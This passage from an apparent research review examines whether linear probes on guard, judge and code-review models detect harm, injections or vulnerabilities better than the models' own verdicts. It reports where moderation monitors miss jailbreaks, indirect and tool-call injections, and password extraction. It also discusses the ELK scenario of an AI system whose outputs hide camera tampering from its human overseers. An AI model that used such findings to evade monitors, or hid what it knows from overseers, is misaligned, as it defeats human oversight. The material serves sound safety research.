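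Classifiers that combine many layers still beat the verdict, by 2.3 points on Qwen and 1.2 on Llama, and both confidence intervals exclude zero. This lead could come from information that the verdict leaves out, or from averaging the outputs of several separately fitted classifiers, which tends to cancel out their individual errors. The verdict comes from one fine-tuned model, so it doesn't benefit from averaging. On the untouched backbones, averaging several single-layer probes raised the score by 4.7 and 3.5 points. Averaging the verdict scores of several fine-tuned guards would show how much of the remaining lead comes from the hidden states.

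## Whether a probe reads the model's knowledge or learns the task

All the gaps in the last two sections compare a guard's verdict with the output of a classifier trained on labels. A probe can learn from those labels where a benchmark draws its line and which words, formats and topics tend to fall on each side. It can therefore outscore the guard by learning the benchmark, even if the guard's hidden states record little beyond the wording of the prompt.

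Suppose a guard's verdicts are right on 82% of prompts and a probe on its hidden states is right on 90% (the numbers are invented). A third classifier, trained on the same labels as the probe, only counts the words in each prompt and has no access to the guard. If it is right on 89%, then seven of the eight points in the internal–output gap can be gained from the labels and word counts alone.

### Control tasks

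Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a number wherever it appeared. Grammar does not predict these tags, so a probe can only learn them by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

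| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large MLP could have memorised nearly any labelling. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that individual words are easier to recognise there.

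Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best solution to that task is a lookup table. Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that control tasks suit properties of words, and that it is less clear how to build them for whole sentences. This is a more practical problem for moderation, because a prompt rarely occurs twice, so a random label for each prompt gives a probe nothing to recognise in the test set.

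One solution is to assign the random labels to groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of thought will succeed. One control gives all states at the same position in the chain the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. On average, the AUROC of probes trained on the real labels is 0.26 to 0.28 higher than that of the second control.

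For a guard, the group could be the dataset a prompt comes from. Random labels for each dataset would show how well a probe can do by recognising the source, and shuffling within a dataset would show whether it separates harmful from harmless prompts there. (Zhang and colleagues' length-matched shuffle is a control of the second type.)

### Belinkov's warnings

Belinkov's review begins with a hypothetical probe score of 87.8. Whether that is high or low depends on comparisons that many studies leave out. Probes on models with random weights already recover a good deal of information, so their score sets a lower bound. A model trained specifically for the task gives an idea of the upper bound.

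A model may also encode a property that its task never required. Belinkov describes an experiment with Ravichander and Hovy in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still predict it from the trained model's states. In another experiment Belinkov reviews, removing properties that probes had easily predicted did not necessarily reduce the model's performance much.

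The most important warning for moderation is that a dataset is an imperfect stand-in for a task. A collection of harmful prompts may differ from a collection of harmless ones in many ways besides harm, and a probe that separates them may have learned one of those other differences.

### The false-security study

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked for those other differences. They trained support vector machines, a standard kind of classifier, as probes on the last layer of general chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each training set combined one collection of harmful prompts with one of ordinary instructions or questions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on unseen prompts from the same two collections.

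Naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short word sequences, scored between 84% and 100% on such pairs, usually above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the model has done very little processing, reached 94% to 98% on one of the pairs. These scores don't prove that the last-layer probes relied on vocabulary, because two classifiers can reach the same score using different information. But they make these benchmarks nearly useless for finding out what information a probe used.

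Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these sanitised prompts correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o reworded the sanitised prompts so that they no longer followed the phrasing of the originals, accuracy rose to 83–100%. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include one about killing a Python process.

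These large effects are convincing evidence that the probes relied on phrasing and trigger words. They are weaker evidence about what the hidden states contain, because the training sets had no harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones. Phrasing therefore separated the two classes about as well as meaning did, and nothing in the training favored probes that used meaning.

The probes also transferred badly to other collections. They caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. A misplaced cutoff could explain some of the misses but not all of them, because one probe on Gemma 3 27B flagged 10% of the harmless instructions in the Dolly collection and none of the requests in HarmBench.

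When Wang and colleagues asked three of the same chat models whether a prompt was safe, the models were right on 96.5 to 100% of prompts in each of four collections, including HarmBench. The internal–output gap is negative here because the written answers are far better than the probe's. The researchers conclude that the models understand harm and that probes fail to capture this understanding. However, they did not ask the models about the sanitised prompts or XSTest, so the written answers may depend on some of the same cues as the probe.

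### Leaving out one dataset at a time

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measures how much a probe gains from training on examples from the same source as the test. The data are about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. They include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, document or tool output that a model reads. Fomin merged two nearly identical datasets, leaving 17, then tested a probe on each dataset after training it on the other 16.

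A logistic regression probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.912 when its training data excluded the test dataset. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe can often predict the label by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A linear classifier on the same hidden states identified the dataset correctly 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the datasets, the probe became slightly worse, which suggests that the directions for source and for harm partly overlap.

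Probe results can be arbitrary. On InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious prompts that all involve tool calls, the probe on Llama flagged 99% of the prompts and the probe on Qwen3.5 2B flagged none. A probe that has never seen this format may put all such prompts on one side of its boundary, whether or not they are malicious. InjecAgent has no harmless tool calls, so it can't be used to check for this.

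Fomin then compared the Llama probe with Llama Guard 3, and with the same Llama model prompted to answer "safe" or "unsafe". The table gives the percentage of attacks caught, with the probe's cutoff set to match each alternative's false alarm rate on ordinary text.

| Attack | Llama Guard 3 | Probe at 3.0% false alarms | Llama as judge | Probe at 4.4% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4 | 63.9 | 85.8 | 67.0 |
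| Jailbreaks | 28.9 | 55.6 | 60.0 | 62.7 |
| Indirect injection | 27.4 | 60.4 | 7.1 | 64.9 |
| Tool-call injection | – | 87.9 | 21.5 | 94.5 |
| Password extraction | 15.2 | 54.1 | 31.8 | 63.4 |

The last two columns may not show that Llama detects injections internally but doesn't report them, even though the probe and the judge use the same weights. The judge's instructions defined only "safe" and "unsafe", while the probe learned from thousands of labelled injections in other datasets. With three examples added to its instructions, the judge caught 46% of indirect injections, compared with 68% for the probe at nearly the same false alarm rate. A "security analyst" framing raised the judge's detection rate to 93%, but it then flagged 19% of harmless prompts.

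Some of the probe's lead may also come from recognising the kind of document in which injections occur. The table counts false alarms only on ordinary text, not on harmless emails and tables with the same layout as the injections. On BIPIA, an injection dataset that does include such harmless cases, the probe's AUROC was only 0.655.

On plain harmful requests, where the label matches the ordinary meaning of "unsafe", both Llama Guard 3 and the judge beat the probe. Part of the gap comes from the token the probe reads. Fomin used the end of the user's message, but the same kind of probe would catch about 84% of harmful requests instead of 70% at the last token before the reply, with a similar number of false alarms.

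The probe's training data also matter. When Fomin removed both collections of harmful requests from training instead of one at a time, the share the probe caught fell from 71% to 45%. The judge caught 86% without any labelled examples.

### Probing after asking

The probes in both studies read hidden states from prompts that did not ask the model to judge anything. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested whether asking the model for a judgment first makes a difference. They used a version of GPT-4o and four tasks: detecting harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews.

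Their baseline puts a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" after the passage and subtracts the logit of "No" from the logit of "Yes", which is the same way a guard's verdict score is calculated. Plain probing applies logistic regression to the last token of the passage, without the question. Prompted probing reads the hidden state after the question, as Cunningham and colleagues' suffix probe does. It uses a layer about three quarters of the way through the model. A probe at a guard's verdict position is always a prompted probe, because the guard's template states the task.

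Asking the model directly was a strong baseline, but both kinds of probe could beat it with enough labels. Prompted probing needed fewer labels than plain probing, and its advantage was greatest when labels were scarce. So a probe can beat the model's own answer on AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, even when the probe reads the state from which the model produces that answer.

The labels could still be the cause, because OpenAI's experts labelled the moderation passages by category and a one-line question conveys little about where they drew the boundaries. Tillman and Mossing made little effort to refine their questions and think their scores for asking the model are probably too low. Including up to 32 labelled examples in the prompt did not help, which is some evidence against the labels being the cause, though the long examples may have degraded the model's performance.

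The probes' lead was largest for wrong factual answers, where the dataset offers a shortcut. The dataset includes only questions that GPT-4o answered either correctly all five times or wrongly all five times, so the question alone determines the label. A probe could do well by learning which topics GPT-4o is bad at, without using any information about a particular answer.

Tillman and Mossing also trained a classifier on both the prompted probe's output and the Yes–No difference, but it did not substantially outperform the better of the two alone. The written answer and the probe therefore seem to draw on much the same information, which the probe uses better once it has enough labels.

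### How many labels a probe needs to beat asking

No single crossover point applies to all tasks. Tillman and Mossing plot the crossover for each task but don't give its value. Their training data contained roughly 600 passages with harassment and 900 with violence, so the crossovers for those two tasks should lie below these figures.

Where the labels come from seems to matter more than how many there are. Fomin's probes were trained on more than 100,000 labels from other datasets and still caught fewer harmful requests than the same model did when asked. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on synthetic conversations and measured how many it took to get half of the eventual improvement. On Gemma 3 27B, the median was 22 conversations for detecting harmful replies and 164 for detecting whether a reply followed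 the user's instructions. When the training conversations were of the same kind as the test, the median was between 7 and 11 for both tasks. Instruction following needed more data mainly because examples of one kind of failure did little to help the probe detect the others.

A small label budget does not protect against surface cues, which a probe can learn from very few examples.

More labels can also change what a probe measures. With 100 examples per class, the directions that Mishra and colleagues learned were almost the same as the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and harmless examples (cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98). With 2,000 examples, the similarity fell to between 0.21 and 0.32. At the end of the request, the direction learned from 2,000 examples had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for the difference in averages. The probe may have learned more about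 the labels, or only to discount noisy and correlated entries of the hidden state.

### Evidence that probes read more than surface cues

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, reports much better transfer than Wang and colleagues did. Llorente-Saguer trained probes for 12 small models on only 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca. On HarmBench and JailbreakBench, which were not used in training, the probes' average AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.98, even with XSTest as the harmless set.

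This result depended on Llorente-Saguer first stripping a surface cue, the final punctuation mark, from every prompt. AdvBench prompts end in a full stop and Alpaca prompts usually don't, so that mark alone separated the original data with an AUROC above 0.99.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wang and colleagues counted errors at a fixed cutoff, while AUROC measures only ranking. A probe can score "kill a Python process" above ordinary harmless prompts, high enough to flag it, but still below most harmful ones. The training sets also differ. AdvBench and Alpaca both consist largely of instructions, so grammatical form is less useful for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones than it is when one class is mostly questions.

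On the same test, at a 1% false alarm rate, Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of harmful prompts and WildGuard caught nearly 100%, compared with 80% for the probes. Both guards are several times larger than the probed models, so the comparison doesn't show whether either guard underuses its own internal representations.

Direct comparisons with text-only classifiers give mixed results. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes clearly beat word-only classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set, much of this lead disappeared, and the probes flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) finds that word-frequency classifiers do well on some standard safety benchmarks but much worse when the test uses new keywords or both classes share a vocabulary.

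Paired examples are a stricter control. Three of Checkervarty's four test sets for harmful replies pair the same user prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that recognises only the topic would score at chance. Probes trained on the same kind of data as the tests averaged an AUROC of at least 0.98 across the four sets. A probe might still infer some labels from the wording of the replies. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) goes further and builds six datasets of pairs that share every word except those that decide the label.

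Neither transfer nor careful pairing removes the probe's advantage of having labels. To remove it, the model's verdict must be tuned on the same labels as the probe. SIREN had labels from its training splits that the guards it beat did not have, and Tillman and Mossing did not fine-tune a model on their data either. They report anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods.

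When researchers have trained linear probes and generative classifiers on the same labels, the probes' lead has mostly disappeared. Generative classifiers outscored linear probes in Cunningham and colleagues' tests, and the two were level on Jiao and Anderson's fine-tuned guards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) finds that probes reading all of a model's layers are competitive with fine-tuned classifiers on a fixed set of jailbreaks, when cutoffs are set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. This result does not show that the probes recover something a fine-tuned classifier misses.

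### Controls for a claim of underuse

A researcher who claims that a guard underuses its representations should be able to show that:

- the probe and the verdict come from the same forward pass of the same guard, with the policy in its input;
- the probe still leads in AUROC, or when both flag the same share of harmless prompts;
- a text-only classifier trained on the probe's labels does not match the probe;
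- the probe does much better on the real labels than on random labels for each source, or on labels shuffled among prompts of similar source and length;
- the lead holds on datasets and requests absent from the probe's training, including harmless prompts with alarming words and pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label;
- the lead remains after the verdict has had the benefit of the same labels, first to reset its cutoff and then to fine-tune the guard.

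## The same gap in models that judge answers and code

Few guard studies compare a probe on a model with that model's own verdict, but research on judges does so on a much larger scale. A judge is a language model that compares or scores other models' answers, and developers use its verdicts to rank systems and produce training data. Mukherjee and Sitaram examined 64 open-weight evaluators, ranging from 0.36 billion to 405 billion parameters, on 14 datasets. Fifty of them form the main panel of judges, which write a verdict as a guard does.

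### Verdicts below chance

In the main task, a judge reads a question and two answers, then writes which answer is better. The difference between the logits of the two labels corresponds to a guard's verdict score. The hardest benchmark is the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the better-looking answer in each pair is the worse one according to human labels.

The 50 judges agreed with the human labels on only 45.6% of these pairs, which is worse than guessing, although the median judge scored 89% on LLMBar's easy pairs. Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained two probes on each judge's activations. The lens probe applies the judge's final normalisation and unembedding after every layer to get a provisional verdict score, then learns a weight for each layer's score. It agreed with the labels on 75.8% of pairs. The residual-stream probe uses the hidden states, reduced to 48 dimensions, and agreed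 on 84.6%.

That is a gap of 39 points. Reversing every verdict would raise the judges' average to only 54.4%, so the probes did more than learn that the judges tend to be wrong on this benchmark.

However, always choosing the shorter answer gives 79.9%. This rule alone would produce 34 points of the probes' 39-point lead. The probes were trained on LLMBar's labels, and hidden states can easily reflect the length of an answer, so a probe could get most of its lead by learning the same rule. The 84.6% is therefore poor evidence that the judges' hidden states represented answer quality.

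To control for this, Mukherjee and Sitaram used regression to remove the influence of nine surface features, including length, position and formatting, before fitting the probe. The residual-stream probe fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for the same procedure with shuffled labels. In a separate test on pairs balanced for length, a probe scored 68.4% and the verdict 48.2%, so about 20 points of the gap remain after controlling for length.

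The correction could remove too little or too much. LLMBar's worse answers may also differ in tone or polish, which the nine features may not capture. Removing traces of length may also remove real information about quality, because the two are closely linked in this benchmark.

### The surface-confound score

The gap varies greatly across the eight benchmarks of paired answers. The table gives the 50 judges' average percentage agreement with human labels. The last column gives the residual-stream probe's lead over the verdict from both orders.

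| Benchmark | Length-only classifier | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Probe | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96 | 62.0 | 68.4 | 90.7 | 22.3 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80 | 48.3 | 45.6 | 84.6 | 39.0 |
| RewardBench, easy | 77 | 69.0 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 6.4 |
| MT-Bench | 62 | 62.6 | 69.7 | 75.6 | 5.9 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 1.5 |
| JudgeBench | 52 | 51.6 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 0.3 |
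| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51 | 56.4 | 60.8 | 64.7 | 3.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 49 | 55.1 | 58.2 | 55.5 | −2.7 |

Scoring both orders corrects for position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Suppose q is how strongly a judge favours answer 1 over answer 2, and b is a constant bonus for whichever answer comes first. The two orders give q + b and q − b, which average to q. Averaging the two orders resembles correcting a guard's threshold, and it needs no labels. It improved the verdict on seven of the eight benchmarks.

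The first column of figures is what Mukherjee and Sitaram call the surface-confound score, the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the lengths of the answers. This score's rank correlation with the lens probe's lead over the one-order verdict is 0.90, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the eight benchmarks in the same order. The correlation is the same when the verdict from both orders is used. The result also holds after adjusting for the judges' accuracy, and dropping any one benchmark leaves the correlation between 0.86 and 0.96.

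The researchers propose that surface cues distort the judge's verdict but leave its internal preference intact. But a high surface-confound score also means that a probe can learn from the labels to use length, which would increase its lead even if the judge had no hidden preference. The correlation alone can't distinguish between these explanations. On RewardBench 2, length alone predicts the labels better than the residual-stream probe does.

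Transfer tests suggest that much of what the probes learn is specific to a benchmark. When the test benchmark was left out of training, probes beat the verdict on only one of the eight benchmarks, although a probe trained on pooled datasets gained about 3 points. On LLMBar, a probe trained on the other 49 judges raised agreement by 8 points without any labels for the judge being tested, but the same approach lowered agreement by 1 point on JudgeBench and 3 points on RewardBench 2.

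Of the eight datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF is the closest to moderation because its labels concern safety. On it, the probe outperforms the one-order verdict by 8.3 points, and averaging the two orders closes 4.4 points of that gap. The remaining 3.9 points include any benefit the probe gets from training on labels.

### Equal labels for the judge and the probe

Mukherjee and Sitaram also fine-tuned the judge on the same 256 labels they used to fit the lens probe. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights alone. The table shows averages over four judges.

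| Method | LLMBar | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original verdict | 43.7 | 54.7 | 66.7 |
| Lens probe | 77.4 | 53.7 | 59.2 |
| Verdict after fine-tuning | 88.1 | 53.7 | 75.3 |

On LLMBar, the fine-tuned verdict beat the probe by nearly 11 points, so a judge trained to make the distinction can express it in a written verdict. On the safety pairs, the lens probe did worse than the original verdict, which used no labels. This comparison did not include the stronger residual-stream probe, but the results match the pattern in guards trained on the same labels as the probe.

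In one experiment, by contrast, the researchers updated every weight of a 24-billion-parameter judge using 3,349 labels, and its accuracy on 590 unseen pairs fell from 70.0% to 65.9%, while a lens probe on the original judge reached 75.3%. Much of the difference came from the safety pairs, where fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 56.9%, but the probe also led by 6.6 points on the rest. The researchers used default training settings and do not claim that probes beat well-tuned fine-tuning. The LoRA result is better evidence on whether the output limits a judge, because a poor training run can fail for many other reasons.

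Labels can also come from a judge's own behaviour, so that they don't depend on a human policy that might differ from the judge's. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, trained probes to predict whether a judge would choose a different answer if the two answers swapped places. The probes use the hidden state just before the first verdict, and the verdict after the swap is used only to label the example.

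Across four judges, the probes had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.85. This was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than the AUROC of a classifier that combined the verdict logits, the judge's stated confidence, the answer lengths and the judge's choice. Without retraining, the probes also reached 0.69 to 0.85 on a second benchmark. This is good evidence that hidden states can contain information about a verdict's reliability that the verdict logits lack, but it doesn't show that hidden states contain the right verdict. On pairs where the choice flipped, the first verdict agreed with the reference label about half the time.

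### Where in the network the verdict forms

Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited the activations of 41 judges to test causal influence as well as decodability. They ran each judge on a pair of answers and on the same pair in reverse order. They then copied the hidden state at the verdict position from the reversed run into the original run, ran the later layers, and checked whether the verdict changed.

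The copied state first changed most verdicts at a median of 0.58 of the network's depth, or roughly layer 23 of 40. The judge's own unembedding first gave the final verdict at a median of 0.91, or roughly layer 36. In 34 of 39 judges, the copied state worked at an earlier layer than the unembedding did. These depths are approximate because the researchers tested only ten depths, with 8 to 12 pairs per judge.

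A middle layer can therefore hold information that determines the verdict before that information aligns with the verdict words. Lv and colleagues also used the guard's own unembedding to plot their layer-by-layer curves for Llama Guard, so the curves may separate much later than the layers that caused the difference.

The edits don't show that the middle layers contain the correct answer, because the copied state could carry the judge's preference for longer answers, which causes many of the wrong verdicts on LLMBar. The depth at which a judge's verdict first changed also didn't predict how much a probe improved on that judge (correlation 0.06).

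Other edits targeted the biases directly. Disabling a small set of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, reduced position bias by 33 to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Removing a length direction from the hidden states changed the researchers' measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. But agreement with human labels did not change. If the judges had the right preference and length bias outweighed it, removing that bias should have made the verdicts more accurate. The result suggests either that later layers barely use the information the probe finds, or that the probe combines features in a way the judge never does.

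### One answer and a rubric

The gap disappeared when judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Mukherjee and Sitaram predicted this, reasoning that a judge with only one answer has no difference in position or length to use. They used 80 human scores from each of two existing benchmarks in Indian languages, Samiksha and Pariksha. The table gives the average correlation with the human scores.

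| Source of the score | Samiksha, 50 judges | Pariksha, 44 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Written score | −0.006 | 0.013 |
| Best layer, chosen on other items | −0.005 | 0.003 |
| Probe | 0.017 | −0.053 |

The probe did no better than the written scores, which were almost uncorrelated with the human scores. With 80 items, chance could easily move one judge's correlation by 0.1. The judges may have been unable to assess these answers at all, like a guard that cannot read a cipher. Their internal representations would then hold no information about answer quality that the written scores failed to use. A fair test of the prediction would need a rubric task on which the written scores are at least moderately accurate.

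Other studies of single-answer scoring do find useful information beyond the written score. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, found that judges give most answers high marks, so they produce many ties. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so 42.5% of pairs were ties.

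They got finer scores by weighting each possible mark i by its probability p(i):

S = Σ_i i · p(i)

For example, if a judge gives 8 a probability of 0.6 and 9 a probability of 0.4, the weighted score is 8.4. If the 0.4 goes to 7 instead, the weighted score is 7.6, although 8 is the most probable mark in both cases. Using weighted scores, or the probability of "yes" when the judge was asked whether an answer was good, improved average accuracy on pairs by up to 5 points. So some of the information lost in the written mark can be recovered from the output probabilities without a probe. Probes helped most when those probabilities were poorly calibrated.

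*Beyond the Surface* (Lai et al., 2025) combines information from several layers to score single answers and reports gains of up to 7.5% over the best alternative. It also finds that middle and upper layers often match human judgments better than the last layer does. These results make the rubric test a weak basis for a general rule about single-answer scoring, though they don't contradict its arithmetic.

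### What carries over to guards

A guard assesses one conversation against a written policy, so it is more like a rubric judge than a judge that compares pairs. If the rubric result held generally, probes should add little to a guard's verdict. The near-zero gap that Jiao and Anderson measured on their fine-tuned guards fits that prediction, as does the small lead on PKU-SafeRLHF. The rubric result itself is weak evidence for the prediction, because the written scores were no better than chance.

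A single text can also offer surface cues. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had judge models score single answers from 1 to 10, then changed only the framing, for example by adding a citation or a note that most reviewers had liked the answer. These changes shifted the scores. In three open-weight judges, pushing the hidden states along a direction computed from these shifts reproduced the biased scores on unaltered answers, and pushing them the other way restored the original scores on altered ones. Random directions had about a tenth of the effect.

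Moderation also has strong surface cues, such as the trigger words and instruction patterns that Wang and colleagues found probes relying on. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) measured how much these cues can inflate a probe's score. Probes on three model families separated harmful and harmless prompts from different sources with an AUROC above 0.99. On the full set of pairs matched for topic and surface form, the same probes scored only 0.59 to 0.69.

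The gap depends on whether a cue misleads the model. On LLMBar, length pushes the judges towards the wrong answer, while the probe learns from the labels to prefer the shorter one. Prompts with alarming words are usually harmful, so on an ordinary moderation benchmark those words help both the guard and the probe. A large gap is more likely where the cue is misleading, as in harmless questions about killing a computer process. A probe trained on such questions could beat the guard by learning to discount the alarming words, as the LLMBar probes could with length.

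Another difference is that most of the 50 judges are general models that were only prompted to judge, not fine-tuned as guards are. The LoRA experiment suggests that fine-tuning can remove much of the gap, so results from these judges may apply more to chat models that operators prompt to moderate than to dedicated guards.

### Models that review code

Code review is closer to moderation in form, since the model labels one piece of text as vulnerable or not. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (Wiryadi, 2026) compares five open-weight models' answers with linear probes on the same models. Wiryadi trained the probes on pairs of Python functions, one vulnerable and one repaired, covering four types of flaw. The test set was 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each fixed by changing a single function.

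The test is whether the vulnerable function scores higher than its repaired version, so it needs no threshold and chance is 50%. For the model's own answer, the score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no" when the model is asked whether the function is vulnerable. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly.

| Model | Probe | Direct question | After written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
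| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61.2 | 43.8 | 57.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66.2 | 49.0 | 55.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 60.8 | 33.6 | 44.7 |
| Devstral-Small | 66.9 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.4 | 50.3 | 56.2 |

The probe does best in every row, but its lead over the score after written reasoning is statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. That model also more often failed to give a verdict than the others did.

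The models' written answers were even less useful, because they gave both functions the same verdict in 72 to 97% of cases. Wiryadi argues that the probabilities contain a signal that the written answer discards. The probabilities do differ between the two functions, but when the models are asked a direct question, the probabilities rank the pair correctly no more often than chance.

Wiryadi does not report a control for length, and a larger study shows why one matters. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) made a similar comparison on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. For six models, the probe ordered about 81% of pairs correctly, the written verdict 50 to 57% (counting ties as half), and the probability of "yes" 45 to 55%. But repairs usually add code, and the repaired function was longer in 87.5% of pairs, so always calling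 the shorter function vulnerable would beat every probe.

The probe kept its lead when Cichoń and Dmitruk compared only pairs of nearly equal length. Across 67 models, the median probe ordered 78% of those pairs correctly, compared with 64% for a classifier based on word frequencies. But on the 125 pairs where the repair removed code, the median fell to 55%. The probe seems to detect the kind of code that repairs add, such as an extra check, rather than vulnerability in general. Python repairs may leave similar traces, which could explain some or all of Wiryadi's 61 to 67%.

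Neither study fine-tuned a reviewer on the pairs that trained its probe, so the probe's advantage may come partly from the labels on those pairs. Cichoń and Dmitruk did test seven models that other developers had tuned for security work. Three of them got more pairs exactly backwards than correct, and for the rest, the share judged correctly was at most 4 percentage points higher than the share judged backwards. This tuning did not teach the models to tell flawed code from its repaired version, but training on matched pairs might.

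## Latent knowledge and what language models say

The studies of judges and code reviewers are part of wider research on latent knowledge, which is information that is present inside a model but missing from its output. That research began with a worry about future AI systems whose work people could not check. Researchers now apply its terms and some of its methods to guards, although guards fit its assumptions poorly.

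### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system controls the vault's machinery. One part of it, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People approve the actions if the predicted footage looks good, but it can look good even when a thief has swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera. The predictor could hardly predict a tampered camera's footage without representing the tampering in some form, yet the predicted video doesn't show it.

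An obvious remedy is to train a second output, the reporter, that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train it on simple scenes where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in scenes people cannot follow. The reporter is much like a probe trained on human labels.

However, two very different reporters would do well in this training. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into terms people understand. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage.

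| Scene | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond plainly in place | yes | yes | yes |
| Obvious theft | no | no | no |
| Theft that the labeller missed | yes | no | yes |
| Hidden theft after training | none | no | yes |

Training on clear scenes cannot distinguish the two reporters, and every labelling mistake favours the human simulator, which copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works even in the worst case, so they reject a proposal if they find one plausible counterexample. They don't claim that training would usually produce the human simulator.

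The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* apply the same standard to later proposals. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the state as a random seed to pick, more or less arbitrarily, one of the situations that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary a lot without translating the predictor's state.

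### Contrast-consistent search

A reporter trained without human labels could not copy human mistakes. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed training one with a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS), which relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false.

CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and takes the model's hidden state for each. The two states differ because one text is true and the other false, but also because the final words differ. To remove the effect of the words, CCS subtracts the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state, and the average "No" state from every "No" state. A linear probe then converts each adjusted state into a probability that the text is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No"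 text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. A probe could minimise this term by outputting 0.5 for every text, so the second term penalises a probe that gives neither text a low probability. For "Are cats mammals?", p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while p⁺ = p⁻ = 0.5 gives 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. CCS answers the question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, so the first pair of values gives "Yes" a probability of 0.85.

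Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets. The table shows average accuracy for five models. (They left out a sixth, which had trained on most of the datasets.)

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 62.8 |
| Model's own answer, cutoff moved to balance the two labels | 67.2 |
| CCS | 71.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7 |

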